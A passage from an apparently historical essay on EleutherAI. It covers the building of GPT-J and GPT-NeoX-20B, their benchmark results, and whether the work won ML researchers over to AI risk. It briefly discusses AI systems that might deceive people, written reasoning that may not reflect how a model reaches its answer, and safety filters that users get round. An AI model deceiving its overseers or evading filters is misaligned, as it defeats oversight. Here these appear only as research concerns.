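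The volunteers began a new codebase for GPUs, GPT-NeoX, and told VentureBeat that they hoped to release a model like GPT-3 as soon as August. By the summer of 2021 they had code that they believed could train a 175-billion-parameter model, but a worldwide GPU shortage had since left them without the hardware to run it.

### GPT-J

GPT-J began during the wait, while the TPUs were idle. By then Google had a newer library, JAX, that was much easier to use on them. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed the model and chose its settings, and Ben Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments. Komatsuzaki thanked EleutherAI for "general assistance" in the announcement, so the collective's best-known product was largely the work of two people. They trained the 6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of the Pile in about five weeks and released it in early June 2021.

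The design follows that of a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with a few changes. One concerns how the network keeps track of word order. In a transformer, a step called attention compares the token at position $m$ with the token at position $n$ by multiplying two lists of numbers, $q$ and $k$. GPT-3 learned a separate signal for every position and added it in at the start. GPT-J rotates $q$ and $k$, two numbers at a time, by an angle in proportion to their positions. The product then depends only on how far apart the two tokens are:

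$$(R_{m\theta}\,q) \cdot (R_{n\theta}\,k) = q \cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

$R$ stands for the rotation and $\theta$ for the angle per position. Komatsuzaki reported that this made the model slightly better.

Another change was purely for speed. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Normally the second step works on the output of the first. In GPT-J both work on the same input $x$, and the layer adds up the results:

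$$x + \text{Attention}(x) + \text{FeedForward}(x)$$

(I have left out the normalisation of $x$.) When several chips share a layer, each computes part of the answer, then they pause to add the parts together. Running the steps side by side requires one such pause instead of two, which raised training speed by about 15%. With this change and the new library, GPT-J processed 151,000 tokens a second, compared with 148,000 on the same hardware for GPT-Neo, which was less than half its size.

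Komatsuzaki reported that GPT-J was nearly level with the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests without worked examples. The trade press repeated the claim, as in InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021), and it holds up fairly well. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), Black, Biderman and colleagues compared GPT-J with Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold access to. Curie scored higher on 12 of 16 language tests and GPT-J on the other four, but the gap was usually less than two percentage points. GPT-J was far better at arithmetic (24% against 3% on adding two-digit numbers), probably because the Pile contains a lot of mathematics. However, OpenAI never confirmed Curie's size, which Gao and colleagues had earlier guessed was 13 billion parameters rather than 6.7 billion, and GPT-J was trained on a third more text than GPT-3.

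Jack Clark, who had argued with Leahy about GPT-2 and had since left OpenAI, covered the release in his newsletter (Clark, 2021, *Import AI 253*). He was struck that a group of "cypherpunk-esque researchers" had published the model and a website for trying it out. He was more puzzled by Google, which was supplying computing power for copies of a rival's model without acknowledging that it was doing so. Clark wondered whether Google's policy was that such models should spread across the internet. He did not agree with all of EleutherAI's reasons for the release, but EleutherAI had published them, whereas Google had not explained its role.

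### GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the autumn of 2021. It had 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, eight in each of twelve servers. Each GPU had 40 GB of memory, which the new model's 20 billion weights would fill at two bytes each. Training needs several times more space for the running averages that guide each adjustment, so the volunteers had to split the model across GPUs in more than one way.

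EleutherAI split the matrices in each layer in half between two GPUs. It also divided the 44 layers into four consecutive groups of eleven, with each pair of GPUs running one group and passing the result to the next pair. A complete copy of the model therefore fit on one eight-GPU server, and the twelve servers held twelve copies. Each copy was trained on different passages, and the servers pooled their corrections after every step to keep the copies identical. This arrangement kept the heaviest traffic inside each server, where connections are fastest. Training took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each.

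The volunteers could not practically test different settings at this size, so they used the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They picked a learning rate between those of its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Black and colleagues admitted that these settings were almost certainly not the best for a model with different data and design.

EleutherAI openly describes the run's problems in its history of its second year. The team took two weeks to get the network between the servers working properly, then started training without having thought about storage. They wanted to keep snapshots of the model from throughout training, but the disk was too small, so somebody had to remember to move the old ones elsewhere. More than once nobody did, and the run crashed. The team had also left the training log public without telling anyone, to see who would notice. The first to notice was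 apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone there ignored for a week.

Well into the run, they found that their code normalised the input to the two halves of each layer separately instead of once, as they had intended. It was too late to start again, and small-scale tests suggested that the mistake made no difference. They had planned to stop at the end of the year, after one pass through the Pile, but the model was still improving, so they began a second pass. They announced the model at the beginning of February 2022 and released the weights on 9 February. In the week between, CoreWeave and a partner were offering it through a service called goose.ai, named after a running joke on the server.

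### The scores, including the bad ones

GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model of its type that anyone could freely download. Its nearest open competitor was a 13-billion-parameter model from Facebook's FairSeq project. Black and colleagues tested both, along with GPT-J, Curie and Davinci (the full-size GPT-3). These are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly without being shown worked examples.

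| Test | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B | FairSeq 13B | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 51.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.2 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 19.6 | 40.9 |

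Davinci beat GPT-NeoX-20B on 14 of 16 language tests, and the gap was widest in general knowledge, where size seems to matter most. GPT-NeoX-20B did better against FairSeq's model, winning 22 of 32 comparisons, losing four and drawing six. Its worst result was on HellaSwag, where it scored four standard deviations below FairSeq's model, which was two-thirds its size. The volunteers called this loss "largely inexplicable". They had first blamed a lack of ordinary prose in the Pile, but GPT-NeoX-20B won by a similar margin on LAMBADA, which also tests prose.

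GPT-NeoX-20B was again strong at arithmetic, subtracting two-digit numbers correctly 68% of the time, against 58% for Davinci. Every model scored below 2% on problems from mathematics competitions. Many of the design choices were meant to help with writing code, but the volunteers didn't test this because they had underestimated the cost.

The scores in the table are comparable with each other because the same software produced them, but not with results from elsewhere. OpenAI had reported 64.3% for GPT-3 on TriviaQA without examples, while the same model got 40.9% in EleutherAI's test. Scores can also depend heavily on the scoring method. When the volunteers worked on a multiple-choice exam, checking whether the model preferred the text of the right answer, and not just its letter, raised the score by about as much as they would expect from going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

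EleutherAI also damaged its own reputation a little when its blog post announcing the model said that it did worse than FairSeq's on LAMBADA and HellaSwag. A bug in the code that joined the pieces of the model together was partly to blame, and the paper used corrected figures. EleutherAI later complained that people still believed the first version. The complaint is fair for LAMBADA, but the model still did worse than FairSeq's on HellaSwag after the correction.

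### How close they came to GPT-3

Parameter counts are a crude way of comparing models, because they ignore how much text each one read. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many again.

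| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 400 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% |

EleutherAI's history gives GPT-NeoX-20B's token count as 400 billion, but the paper's 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens come to 472 billion. The paper's hardware figures allow a rough check. The 96 GPUs each sustained 117 trillion operations a second for 1,830 hours, for a total of 7.4 × 10²² operations. To save memory, the volunteers discarded intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which raises the formula's six operations per parameter per token to eight. Dividing the total by eight and by 20 billion parameters gives about 460 billion tokens, so the paper's number looks right and the history's looks like a loose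 recollection.

By this measure, GPT-NeoX-20B took a little under a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3, though it had only a ninth of the parameters. It also made better use of that computation. A few months after its training began, DeepMind found that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model when the model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two, while GPT-NeoX-20B reached 24 simply because the volunteers noticed that it was still improving and kept training it.

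EleutherAI never trained the 175-billion-parameter model. Training the 20-billion-parameter model took 76 days on CoreWeave's cluster, and at the same efficiency GPT-3 would have taken about fourteen months. On the TPUs that trained GPT-J, it would have taken around two years, close to the team's initial estimate. Nobody ran the code at full scale, so there may have been other problems, but the lack of chips alone was enough to stop the team. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that the released models were "much less capable than GPT-3".

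### Unpaid work

EleutherAI had no formal members. Anyone could join the server, read almost everything and offer to help. According to Phang and colleagues, someone would start a project alone, often after reading a new paper, and recruit others once it looked promising. The project might then get its own channel and a share of the donated computing time. Nearly all the discussion was written and public, so newcomers could read back through months of it, and people in distant time zones could work on the same problem without being online at the same time.

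Many of them used pseudonyms. Gao was "bmk" on the server, and Wang published the GPT-J code as "kingoflolz". The Eye, an online archive, hosted the datasets and models. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that he knew its operator only as The Archivist and thought he might be an international fugitive. Where a contributor had worked or studied mattered little. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate at Penn State, joined intending to watch and became the third author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. That paper names Black as lead developer and Biderman as lead scientist and project manager. It also credits others with particular jobs, including four people who wrote about what the model meant for alignment.

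The same looseness made the group slow. Phang and colleagues write that volunteers would lose interest, deliver late or not deliver. Most had jobs or were finishing degrees. When people asked when the big model would be ready, Leahy told them that every such question pushed the date back a week. He later concluded that people won't do boring work unless you pay them, and a large training run involves plenty of it, such as moving files off a disk before it fills up. GPT-J avoided this problem because two people could do most of the work. GPT-NeoX-20B was released more than a year after the agreement with CoreWeave, though the chip shortage caused much of the delay.

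After February 2022 the server went so quiet that those who remained sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Several of the leading volunteers had left for paid jobs. Biderman thought the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. By the end of that year other organisations had released open models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI stopped building ever larger models and turned to studying existing ones. It had kept the snapshots of GPT-NeoX-20B that had crashed the run and promised them to any researcher who asked, but nobody had seriously asked by the time it wrote up its second year.

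## The case that building models won a hearing for AI risk

In 2022 Leahy, who was by then running Conjecture, a new alignment company, discussed EleutherAI's record with AI podcast host Michaël Trazzi. He said the group had deliberately made a space open to ML researchers and respectful of their norms. Its members had "street cred" because they did ML research themselves, and weren't "just some dude talking about logical induction", a dig at the kind of mathematics MIRI was known for. He said alignment was high status on the server, where people treated it as a serious subject rather than the hobby of a few people in Berkeley. He thought this attitude had spread, though he didn't call the result a resounding success.

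One can break his claim into five premises:

1. ML researchers judge a speaker by the speaker's technical work.
2. A working model is good evidence of such work.
3. EleutherAI's models drew ML researchers to its server.
4. On the server, they met alignment as a normal topic.
5. Some of them came to take it seriously.

This version of the view is fairly modest. It doesn't require that most ML researchers visited the server, that a language model proves anything about AI risk, or that the essays were bad. Leahy got his ideas from those essays and praised Yudkowsky in the same interview. The alignment field had at most a few hundred full-time researchers in 2020, so the view could be true and important even if it held for only a few dozen people.

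### Why the speaker matters

Leahy thinks plain statements of AI risk fail because some ideas, which he calls antimemes, are hard to take in, either because they are boring or because they hurt the listener's pride. In his view, stating an antimeme directly doesn't work, so you have to convey it indirectly, through stories or the mood of a place. The argument for AI risk is a good candidate, since it implies to ML researchers that success in their own field might kill everyone. This sounds like an accusation when a stranger says it, and is easier to take in from someone who spent the same week struggling with the same software.

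A more mundane explanation is that researchers are busy. The argument for AI risk takes hours to read and longer to check, and well-known researchers get more arguments from strangers than they can check. Looking at what a stranger has done is a quick way to decide whose arguments to read. The thread under LeCun's 2019 article fits this explanation, since LeCun answered the main objection at length only after Bengio had attributed it to Russell.

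But researchers may have judged arguments by how useful they were, regardless of who made them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave ML researchers experiments to run, while MIRI's work on logic did not, and that alone could explain why the first did better. The paper also came from researchers with strong ML credentials, so this case can't separate the two explanations. Ng's dismissal is a bit more informative because he argued that human-level AI needed different algorithms. A better language model might have been evidence against that, whereas a more distinguished speaker would not have been. If researchers cared most about usefulness and evidence, EleutherAI's models may have mattered more as things to experiment on than as proof that their makers deserved attention.

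### What a trained model shows about its makers

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with the people who do that work without being able to do it oneself. Collins gained interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and most of the physicists who read the answers could not tell which were his.

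Most of the writers on AI risk whom ML researchers ignored had neither kind of expertise in neural networks. EleutherAI's volunteers could show that they had the first kind because they had trained networks with billions of weights, which is very hard to do without understanding how to train a network, and other people could download the results and test them. An essay on AI is weaker evidence because anybody can write one without that understanding.

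Bayes' rule shows how much a sceptical researcher should conclude from this. For any hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a machine learning researcher thinks that one in fifty strangers who write about AI catastrophe understands large language models, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that people who understand these models are 200 times as likely to have trained a good one as those who don't. (Both numbers are invented.) When the researcher learns that one of these strangers has trained a good model, the odds that the stranger understands them rise to 200 to 49, or a probability of about 80%, which makes the stranger worth an hour of the researcher's time.

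Let $H$ be the hypothesis that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. A group of volunteers is about equally likely to train GPT-J successfully whether or not $H$ is true, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. Building a model can therefore get its makers a hearing, but it gives the audience almost no reason to agree with them. Leahy's view requires only that they get the hearing. Even if people who build these systems probably judge their future better than others do, that doesn't clearly favor EleutherAI's conclusion, because LeCun had far more experience than anyone there and came to the opposite one.

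It is also unclear whose skill the models showed. The list of contributions in Black and colleagues' GPT-NeoX-20B paper credits Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell with the part on alignment. Gao also worked on testing the model and on how it divides text into tokens, but the list mentions the other three for nothing else. Leahy had helped to build the Pile and GPT-Neo, so his credibility didn't rest only on other people's work. Still, the people who made the argument were largely not the ones who did most of the engineering. This matters less if the credit went to the group as a whole, which is roughly what Leahy described.

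### What building taught them

Leahy also claimed that building the models taught him things that reading papers could not. He recalled alignment researchers telling him to study GPT-2 instead and challenging him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. He told Trazzi that he could have named three but thought the question missed the point, which was to look very hard at these systems and see what turned up. He said that most of what he knew, and most of his advantage over others, came from that period.

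This is plausible for the craft of training. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working one. In February 2022 Black and colleagues similarly called much of the process of training language models "effectively a folk art" that only staff at a few private companies could learn. They found very little research, for example, on how large a model's vocabulary of tokens should be.

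Black and colleagues also found a surprising difference in how much models gained from five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J's average score rose by 5.3 percentage points and GPT-NeoX-20B's by 6.0, while two FairSeq models of roughly similar size, with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, gained only 0.5 and 1.8. Other researchers had tested GPT-3 on a multiple-choice exam and concluded that worked examples didn't help there. Black and colleagues found that this was peculiar to GPT-3 and took it as a warning against drawing conclusions from a single model.

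However, anyone could have run that comparison once the models were public, without having trained any of them. The knowledge that only the builders could gain was mostly about how to train models, such as which settings keep a run stable or how to divide a network among GPUs. AI companies want to know this, but it has less to do with whether a future system would resist being switched off. It was probably more valuable for getting on with ML researchers, because it gave the volunteers something to discuss with them.

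That points to another weakness in the argument. If competent conversation is enough, as Collins's test suggests, the founders might have won the same hearing by learning to talk about neural networks without training any large ones. But people acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with practitioners, and in 2020 those who trained large models worked inside a few companies. The server gave outsiders another place to learn. Phang and colleagues report that many members only took part in discussions and never joined a project, so the expertise most of them gained would have been interactional.

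### The AIDS activists

Outsiders have won standing with scientists before, and the best-studied case is American AIDS activists in the 1980s and early 1990s. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how they gained credibility with AIDS researchers and government officials, and how this changed how the research worked. They began as protesters, most of them without scientific training. They taught themselves virology, immunology and trial statistics, went to the conferences, and learned to put their complaints in the researchers' own terms. In time, researchers gave some of them seats on the committees that planned the trials.

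The parallel with EleutherAI is close up to this point. Both groups had a message that experts found easy to dismiss, and learned the experts' field to deliver it. Both also found some experts who were already sympathetic. Some statisticians had thought for years that drug trials were too rigid, and Russell and Bengio already took AI risk seriously.

But the activists were arguing about the trials themselves. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the disputes after the drug AZT was approved in 1987 were about how the United States tests and approves drugs. The activists knew that patients who feared they had been given a placebo would share their pills with other patients or quietly take a second drug, so a trial that forbade this on paper was producing worse data than its designers supposed. Their knowledge was therefore direct evidence for their claims,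 and the first fraction in Bayes' rule was well above 1. EleutherAI's skill was in training the models of 2021, while its message was about systems that did not yet exist.

They also had bargaining power, because no trial can run without patients. EleutherAI had nothing comparable once it had published its models.

When Leahy explained AI risk on The Jim Rutt Show in 2021 (*Transcript of Currents 038*), he barely used what he had learned from training models. He talked about companies that find loopholes in tax law, and about a food industry that learned to sell what tastes good instead of what is healthy. He also repeated Biderman's example of a change to Google Maps that sent heavy traffic through a quiet part of Los Angeles. If people can't get such simple systems to do what they want, he asked, why expect to control a much more intelligent one? This is a good way to introduce the problem,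 but a writer who had never trained a model could have made the same case. The argument was the same as before EleutherAI built its models, though the models may have changed who was willing to listen.

### Who came to the server

Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI's volunteers planned and debugged everything in public, so researchers stuck on similar problems elsewhere would join in to offer suggestions or describe their own failures. The joking tone also made people more willing to share half-tested guesses and negative results, which they would rarely put in a paper. Leahy told Trazzi that several university professors first came because of the group's interest in scaling.

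The finished models explain only part of this. The attempt alone attracted Shivanshu Purohit, who later worked on GPT-NeoX-20B. He heard about the server in August 2020, before EleutherAI had released anything, and was curious how a group of strangers could even dare to copy GPT-3. Other people came for reasons that had little to do with language models. According to EleutherAI, biologists and chemists joined to help copy AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and eventually there were enough of them to need their own server. A channel for computer-generated art also drew a crowd, and its bot had produced over 35,000 images by July 2021.

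Most people who used the models probably never visited the server. Someone who downloaded GPT-J from Hugging Face got the weights and some instructions, and had no reason to meet anyone worried about AI.

### Alignment next door to engineering

Those who did visit could hardly miss alignment, which came up in many conversations outside its own channel. The server had few general discussion channels, so conversations ran into each other. A visitor called Zermelane found the place "unexpectedly terrifying", describing people who joked about AI taking the Earth apart as cheerfully as they chatted about practical work and good test results. Gao compared the situation to a Manhattan Project run by "random nobodies from the internet" on a hundred-thousandth of the funding, with setting fire to the atmosphere as the expected outcome.

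EleutherAI later wrote that its single alignment channel grew into several, on different parts of the problem. Volunteers ran one reading group for beginners, using their own version of a course by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, and another on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Interpretability suited the audience because ML researchers could start on it with the skills they already had. The group also held regular voice calls about alignment.

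Leahy called all this "very much intentional", but EleutherAI's other accounts only partly support that. In July 2021 the group said that safety research had always been a primary motivation. In a later account, it said that alignment was "not the primary focus" at first, although many core members thought it important, and that it became central only as the group grew. Both statements can be true if the first is about what motivated the founders and the second is about how people spent their time. Still, it seems that the culture Leahy described took a while to develop and that he remembered it as more planned than it was.

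Phang and colleagues compare EleutherAI with two other open research groups: BigScience, a large international collaboration, and LAION, which publishes collections of images and text. Both considered possible harms. BigScience put conditions on the use of its models, and LAION released a tool for detecting sexual images. But neither paid much attention to technical alignment or to the possibility of human extinction. This is EleutherAI's description of its peers and may be a little unfair, but the general picture is right. In 2022 BigScience released a model the size of GPT-3, which EleutherAI never managed, but this did not make AI risk a normal topic among its hundreds of researchers. So building models was not enough to win AI risk a hearing; it also took founders who believed in the argument and kept bringing it up.

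Even at EleutherAI, a researcher could come to fix a bug and then leave. Horace He, who worked on both the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B, wrote in 2021 that the people who stayed shared only an interest in pushing AI research forward.

A deeper objection is that newcomers who pick up a belief because people they admire hold it may never examine it, and a false belief would spread just as well this way. A full hearing requires people to answer the argument, and they can pick up a server's attitudes without doing that. The best defence is that status was already working against AI risk in the rest of the field, where some researchers laughed at the idea without examining it. A place where nobody laughed would at least remove that obstacle, and the reading groups gave people a chance to examine the argument.

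### The argument in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper

The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B could reach people who never visited the server. In the February 2022 version, Black and colleagues begin the broader impacts section by saying that AI able to transform the world is approaching and will do catastrophic damage if its values do not match human values. Their reasons include instrumental convergence, and they add that even with the right goal, training might produce a part of the system that deceives people to get something else.

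Black and colleagues next connect this to language models, which the GPT-3 paper had not done. Much of the earlier work on alignment left out how an AI would be built, because nobody knew. They thought, as Leahy had told Rutt, that the first dangerous systems might work much like GPT-3, so existing models were worth studying. They admit that a language model is not much like the single-minded agents in the older arguments, since its apparent goals change with the prompt. They treat this difference as both an opportunity and a difficulty.

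They suggest five lines of research. One is to reverse-engineer the network to find deceptive processes before they cause harm. Another is to have a model write out its reasoning as an "internal monologue", though they warn that the written reasoning may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. A third is to test whether an agent imitated by a language model, which copies how people behave, is less inclined to seek power than an agent trained to maximise a reward. A model can imitate an agent because it can continue a story about a character who is pursuing a goal. The other two are to use what a model has learned about human values as a training signal, and to use models as assistants in alignment research. Like the problems in "Concrete Problems", these are problems an ML researcher could start on without first settling whether AI threatens human survival.

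By April, Black and colleagues had cut the opening from the paper and moved the research suggestions to an appendix, beside a new passage on AI ethics, the study of harms from present systems. The revised paper now describes alignment as a concern with future AI of human or superhuman intelligence, but it doesn't say that such AI might be catastrophic, and it no longer cites Yudkowsky's work. The main text still defends releasing the model and mentions alignment researchers among those who would benefit.

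The paper later appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on large language models. The group may have cut the passage to save space, to suit reviewers, or because some of the paper's seventeen writers never liked it. The final version includes the research programme but omits the reason it was urgent. This counts somewhat against Leahy's view, because the paper was the group's best opportunity to use its new credibility with a wide ML audience.

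### Gao's post on scaling

The group's other main statement was a long post by Leo Gao in 2021 about what scaling meant for alignment. It starts from a pattern that researchers at OpenAI had measured in early 2020. As one adds computation $C$, a language model's average loss per token $L$ falls along a smooth curve:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$C_0$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is about 0.05. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Gao pointed out that the curve can't go on forever. It approaches zero, but nobody can predict human writing perfectly, so the loss must stay above zero.

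He thought the loss might level off well above the floor, in which case language models would never become very dangerous. Or it might keep falling until it was close to the floor, in which case he expected the model to have learned a great deal about the world that produces the text. Suppose a model has learned to imitate Wikipedia articles and then has to imitate tweets as well. If it has learned only which words go together, it has to learn tweets almost from scratch, but if it has some internal representation of people and what they write about, it can reuse most of that. More varied text therefore favours models that represent the world. He had just put together the Pile, which may have suggested this idea to him.

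Gao mainly worried about the order in which a model learns. Good grammar lowers the loss much more than good logic does, so a model might spend years of scaling on grammar and trivia, then suddenly improve at reasoning when it ran out of easier things to learn, and the loss curve would give little warning. He also discussed several ways to make such a model safe. One was to find its internal representation of human values and use that to guide another system, which he gave roughly a 10% chance of working.

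The post is good evidence that building models gave the group insights to share. Gao wrote it because he thought EleutherAI's members had intuitions about language models that other alignment researchers lacked. But it is weak evidence that ML researchers listened, because he published it on a forum for people who already worked on alignment. It brought knowledge from ML to the alignment field, while Leahy's claim is about the alignment field's influence on ML.

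### Persuading people or sorting them

Leahy told Trazzi that many ML researchers he knew had started to take alignment seriously, and he mentioned the professors and several members who had changed jobs. These cases are hard to interpret without knowing what the same people would have done without EleutherAI, especially since GPT-3 itself was changing minds at the time.

A year earlier, Leahy had told The Jim Rutt Show that when people first hear about AI risk, about half tend to find it so obvious that they wonder why he is telling them, and the other half tend to get angry and call it nonsense. He admitted that this was a caricature, but if it is even roughly true, the server may have kept the first half and lost the second, and so filled up with people who took AI risk seriously without persuading anybody. The professors would be evidence against this if they had known the argument and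 rejected it before they arrived. If they had never come across it, EleutherAI introduced them to the idea, which is still worth something, but an essay could have done the same if they had been willing to read one.

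## The case that the hearing was for open models and not for AI risk

Leahy argues that respect for EleutherAI's models carried over to the subject of AI risk, but it may not have. Researchers can use a free model without caring about its makers' worries. On this reading, ML researchers welcomed EleutherAI because it gave them weights, data and code that companies were keeping to themselves, and they came to trust its members on open research but not on AI risk.

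EleutherAI could also win a hearing for openness easily, because most ML researchers already believed in it. Phang and colleagues end their account of EleutherAI by recalling that, some twenty years earlier, forty researchers resigned from the board of the journal *Machine Learning*, which charged for access, to support a free one. They present EleutherAI as continuing that tradition. A speaker needs little credibility to tell people what they already think, so the warm welcome for open models is poor evidence of how the same researchers would receive arguments about AI risk, which many of them found silly.

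### How EleutherAI explained itself

According to Phang and colleagues, people took part because they wanted a model like GPT-3 to be available for "public use, study, and scrutiny". They hoped this would support open research and stop companies from hiding the dangers of such models, which could mean anything from biased text to extinction. Phang and colleagues report that others received the work positively, and they attribute much of its success to doing research in public.

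Alignment gets a short paragraph, in which they say that EleutherAI had focused on it from the start. But the work they list is mostly language models, the Pile, and software for training and testing models. The interpretability research was still unpublished in October 2022, and the public output on alignment was mainly a series of blog posts. An ML researcher who judged the group by its publications would have seen people who made models and datasets. (The paper is about working in public, so one would expect it to stress openness. The list of publications is harder to explain away.)

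The timing also fits poorly with Leahy's account. EleutherAI made its name with ML researchers in 2021 and early 2022, when its members mostly just discussed alignment while working on other projects. Alignment became central only as the group grew, and according to EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, the founders then left to work on it full time at Conjecture and OpenAI.

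The essayists' argument did appear in a paper for ML researchers six months after EleutherAI began. In the Pile paper, Gao and colleagues report serious concern that AI may soon outdo people at all economically relevant tasks, and say that nobody knows how to align such systems properly. They cite Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell. But people came to the paper for the data. According to CoreWeave (2022), Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic all used the Pile to train models, and an engineer could do that without reading the passage about AI risk.

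### Biderman at the Senate

In late 2023 Stella Biderman, by then EleutherAI's executive director, submitted a statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer held to advise the US Senate. In the statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman wrote that the founders had felt that withholding models like GPT-3 stifled innovation and research on the models' abilities, failures and biases. She did not mention that several of them also feared a catastrophe from AI.

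Biderman asked for more public computing power for researchers. She wrote that the one thing the forum should remember was that the law on copyright and AI training needed clarifying. She called AI safety "a real and pressing issue", but her examples were of products that don't work, such as safety filters on commercial models that users easily get round and tools that can't reliably detect machine-written text. In her view, closed models are not safe, because secrecy only hides their dangers. A senator could accept this whole argument about safety without considering whether people might lose control of an AI system.

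The statement also gives some direct evidence of what academics valued. Google built Minerva, a language model for mathematics, in June 2022 but did not let mathematicians use it. When Biderman mentioned at a US National Academies workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing it, a dozen academics thanked her afterwards. After EleutherAI released its version, academics at more than a dozen universities got in touch to say they were excited. These people were grateful for access to a useful tool. Someone worried about AI risk might well have called the same project capabilities research.

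One shouldn't infer too much about Biderman's beliefs from what she left out. People who advise governments often keep quiet about extinction, which habryka and OliviaJ discuss at length in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, admitted being tempted to mention it only briefly, because it takes so long to argue from extinction risk to a particular policy. But whatever Biderman's reasons, she used EleutherAI's reputation to argue for open research before an audience of senators.

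### What the sponsors wanted

None of the sponsors that Phang and colleagues thank had AI risk as its main business. They include companies that rent out processors, Google's TPU programme, Stability AI and the investor Nat Friedman. CoreWeave, which had supplied GPUs in exchange for thanks and an open model, had a fairly clear commercial motive. GooseAI, its joint venture with Anlatan, sold access to GPT-NeoX-20B before the free release. Anlatan's main product was NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted writing and "virtual companionship". CoreWeave told customers of other services that they could save over 70% by changing two lines of code.

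The press release mentions safety as something EleutherAI hoped to make easier to study, and describes the group as focused on alignment, scaling and open-source research. CoreWeave evidently knew that its partner cared about alignment, but it did not need to share that concern, and EleutherAI did not insist on it. EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) directed readers who wanted a demonstration to GooseAI.

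In 2023, anonymous critics of Conjecture cited GooseAI as evidence that EleutherAI's supporters mainly wanted access to capable models and had limited interest in safety. They also guessed that the need to please sponsors had held back the group's safety work. The first claim fits what CoreWeave did. The second has less support, because the volunteers had planned to publish a large model before CoreWeave approached them. A cloud company's motives are only indirect evidence about ML researchers, but they do show that EleutherAI could get what it needed without persuading its backers of anything about AI risk.

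### A refusal from the people who cared most

At least one funder concerned with AI risk was not keen on EleutherAI, which suggests that EleutherAI had not become known as an AI risk group. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work to reduce catastrophic risks, turned down Leahy's application for money for EleutherAI. Oliver Habryka, who was one of the fund's managers and also runs the forum LessWrong, recalled the decision in an email to Yudkowsky on 2 April 2023, which he later quoted in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. He wrote that the fund rejected the application because the work "mostly seemed like capabilities-research", but said it would be interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people.

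The fund's managers knew what the founders believed and still classified EleutherAI by what it made. ML researchers knew much less about those beliefs, so they had even less reason to think of it as an AI risk group. But the email is Habryka's recollection, and he distrusted Leahy by the time he wrote it. He was warning Yudkowsky about Conjecture, and he complained that Leahy had been giving people a false account of the refusal. In that account, Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had rejected EleutherAI because it did not support alignment research at such an early stage. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had never considered an application.

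Biderman replied that Open Philanthropy had since recommended a grant of about $2.6 million for EleutherAI's interpretability research, and that getting it had been pleasant and very easy. Open Philanthropy lists the grant as $2,642,273 over four years (Biderman remembered three), as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The grant shows that AI risk funders had nothing against EleutherAI itself, but it doesn't contradict Habryka, because the money was for the kind of research his fund had offered to support. Biderman added that some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised that the two organisations had interests in common. If people whose job was to fund work on AI risk were surprised, the average ML researcher probably didn't associate EleutherAI with the subject either.

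### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

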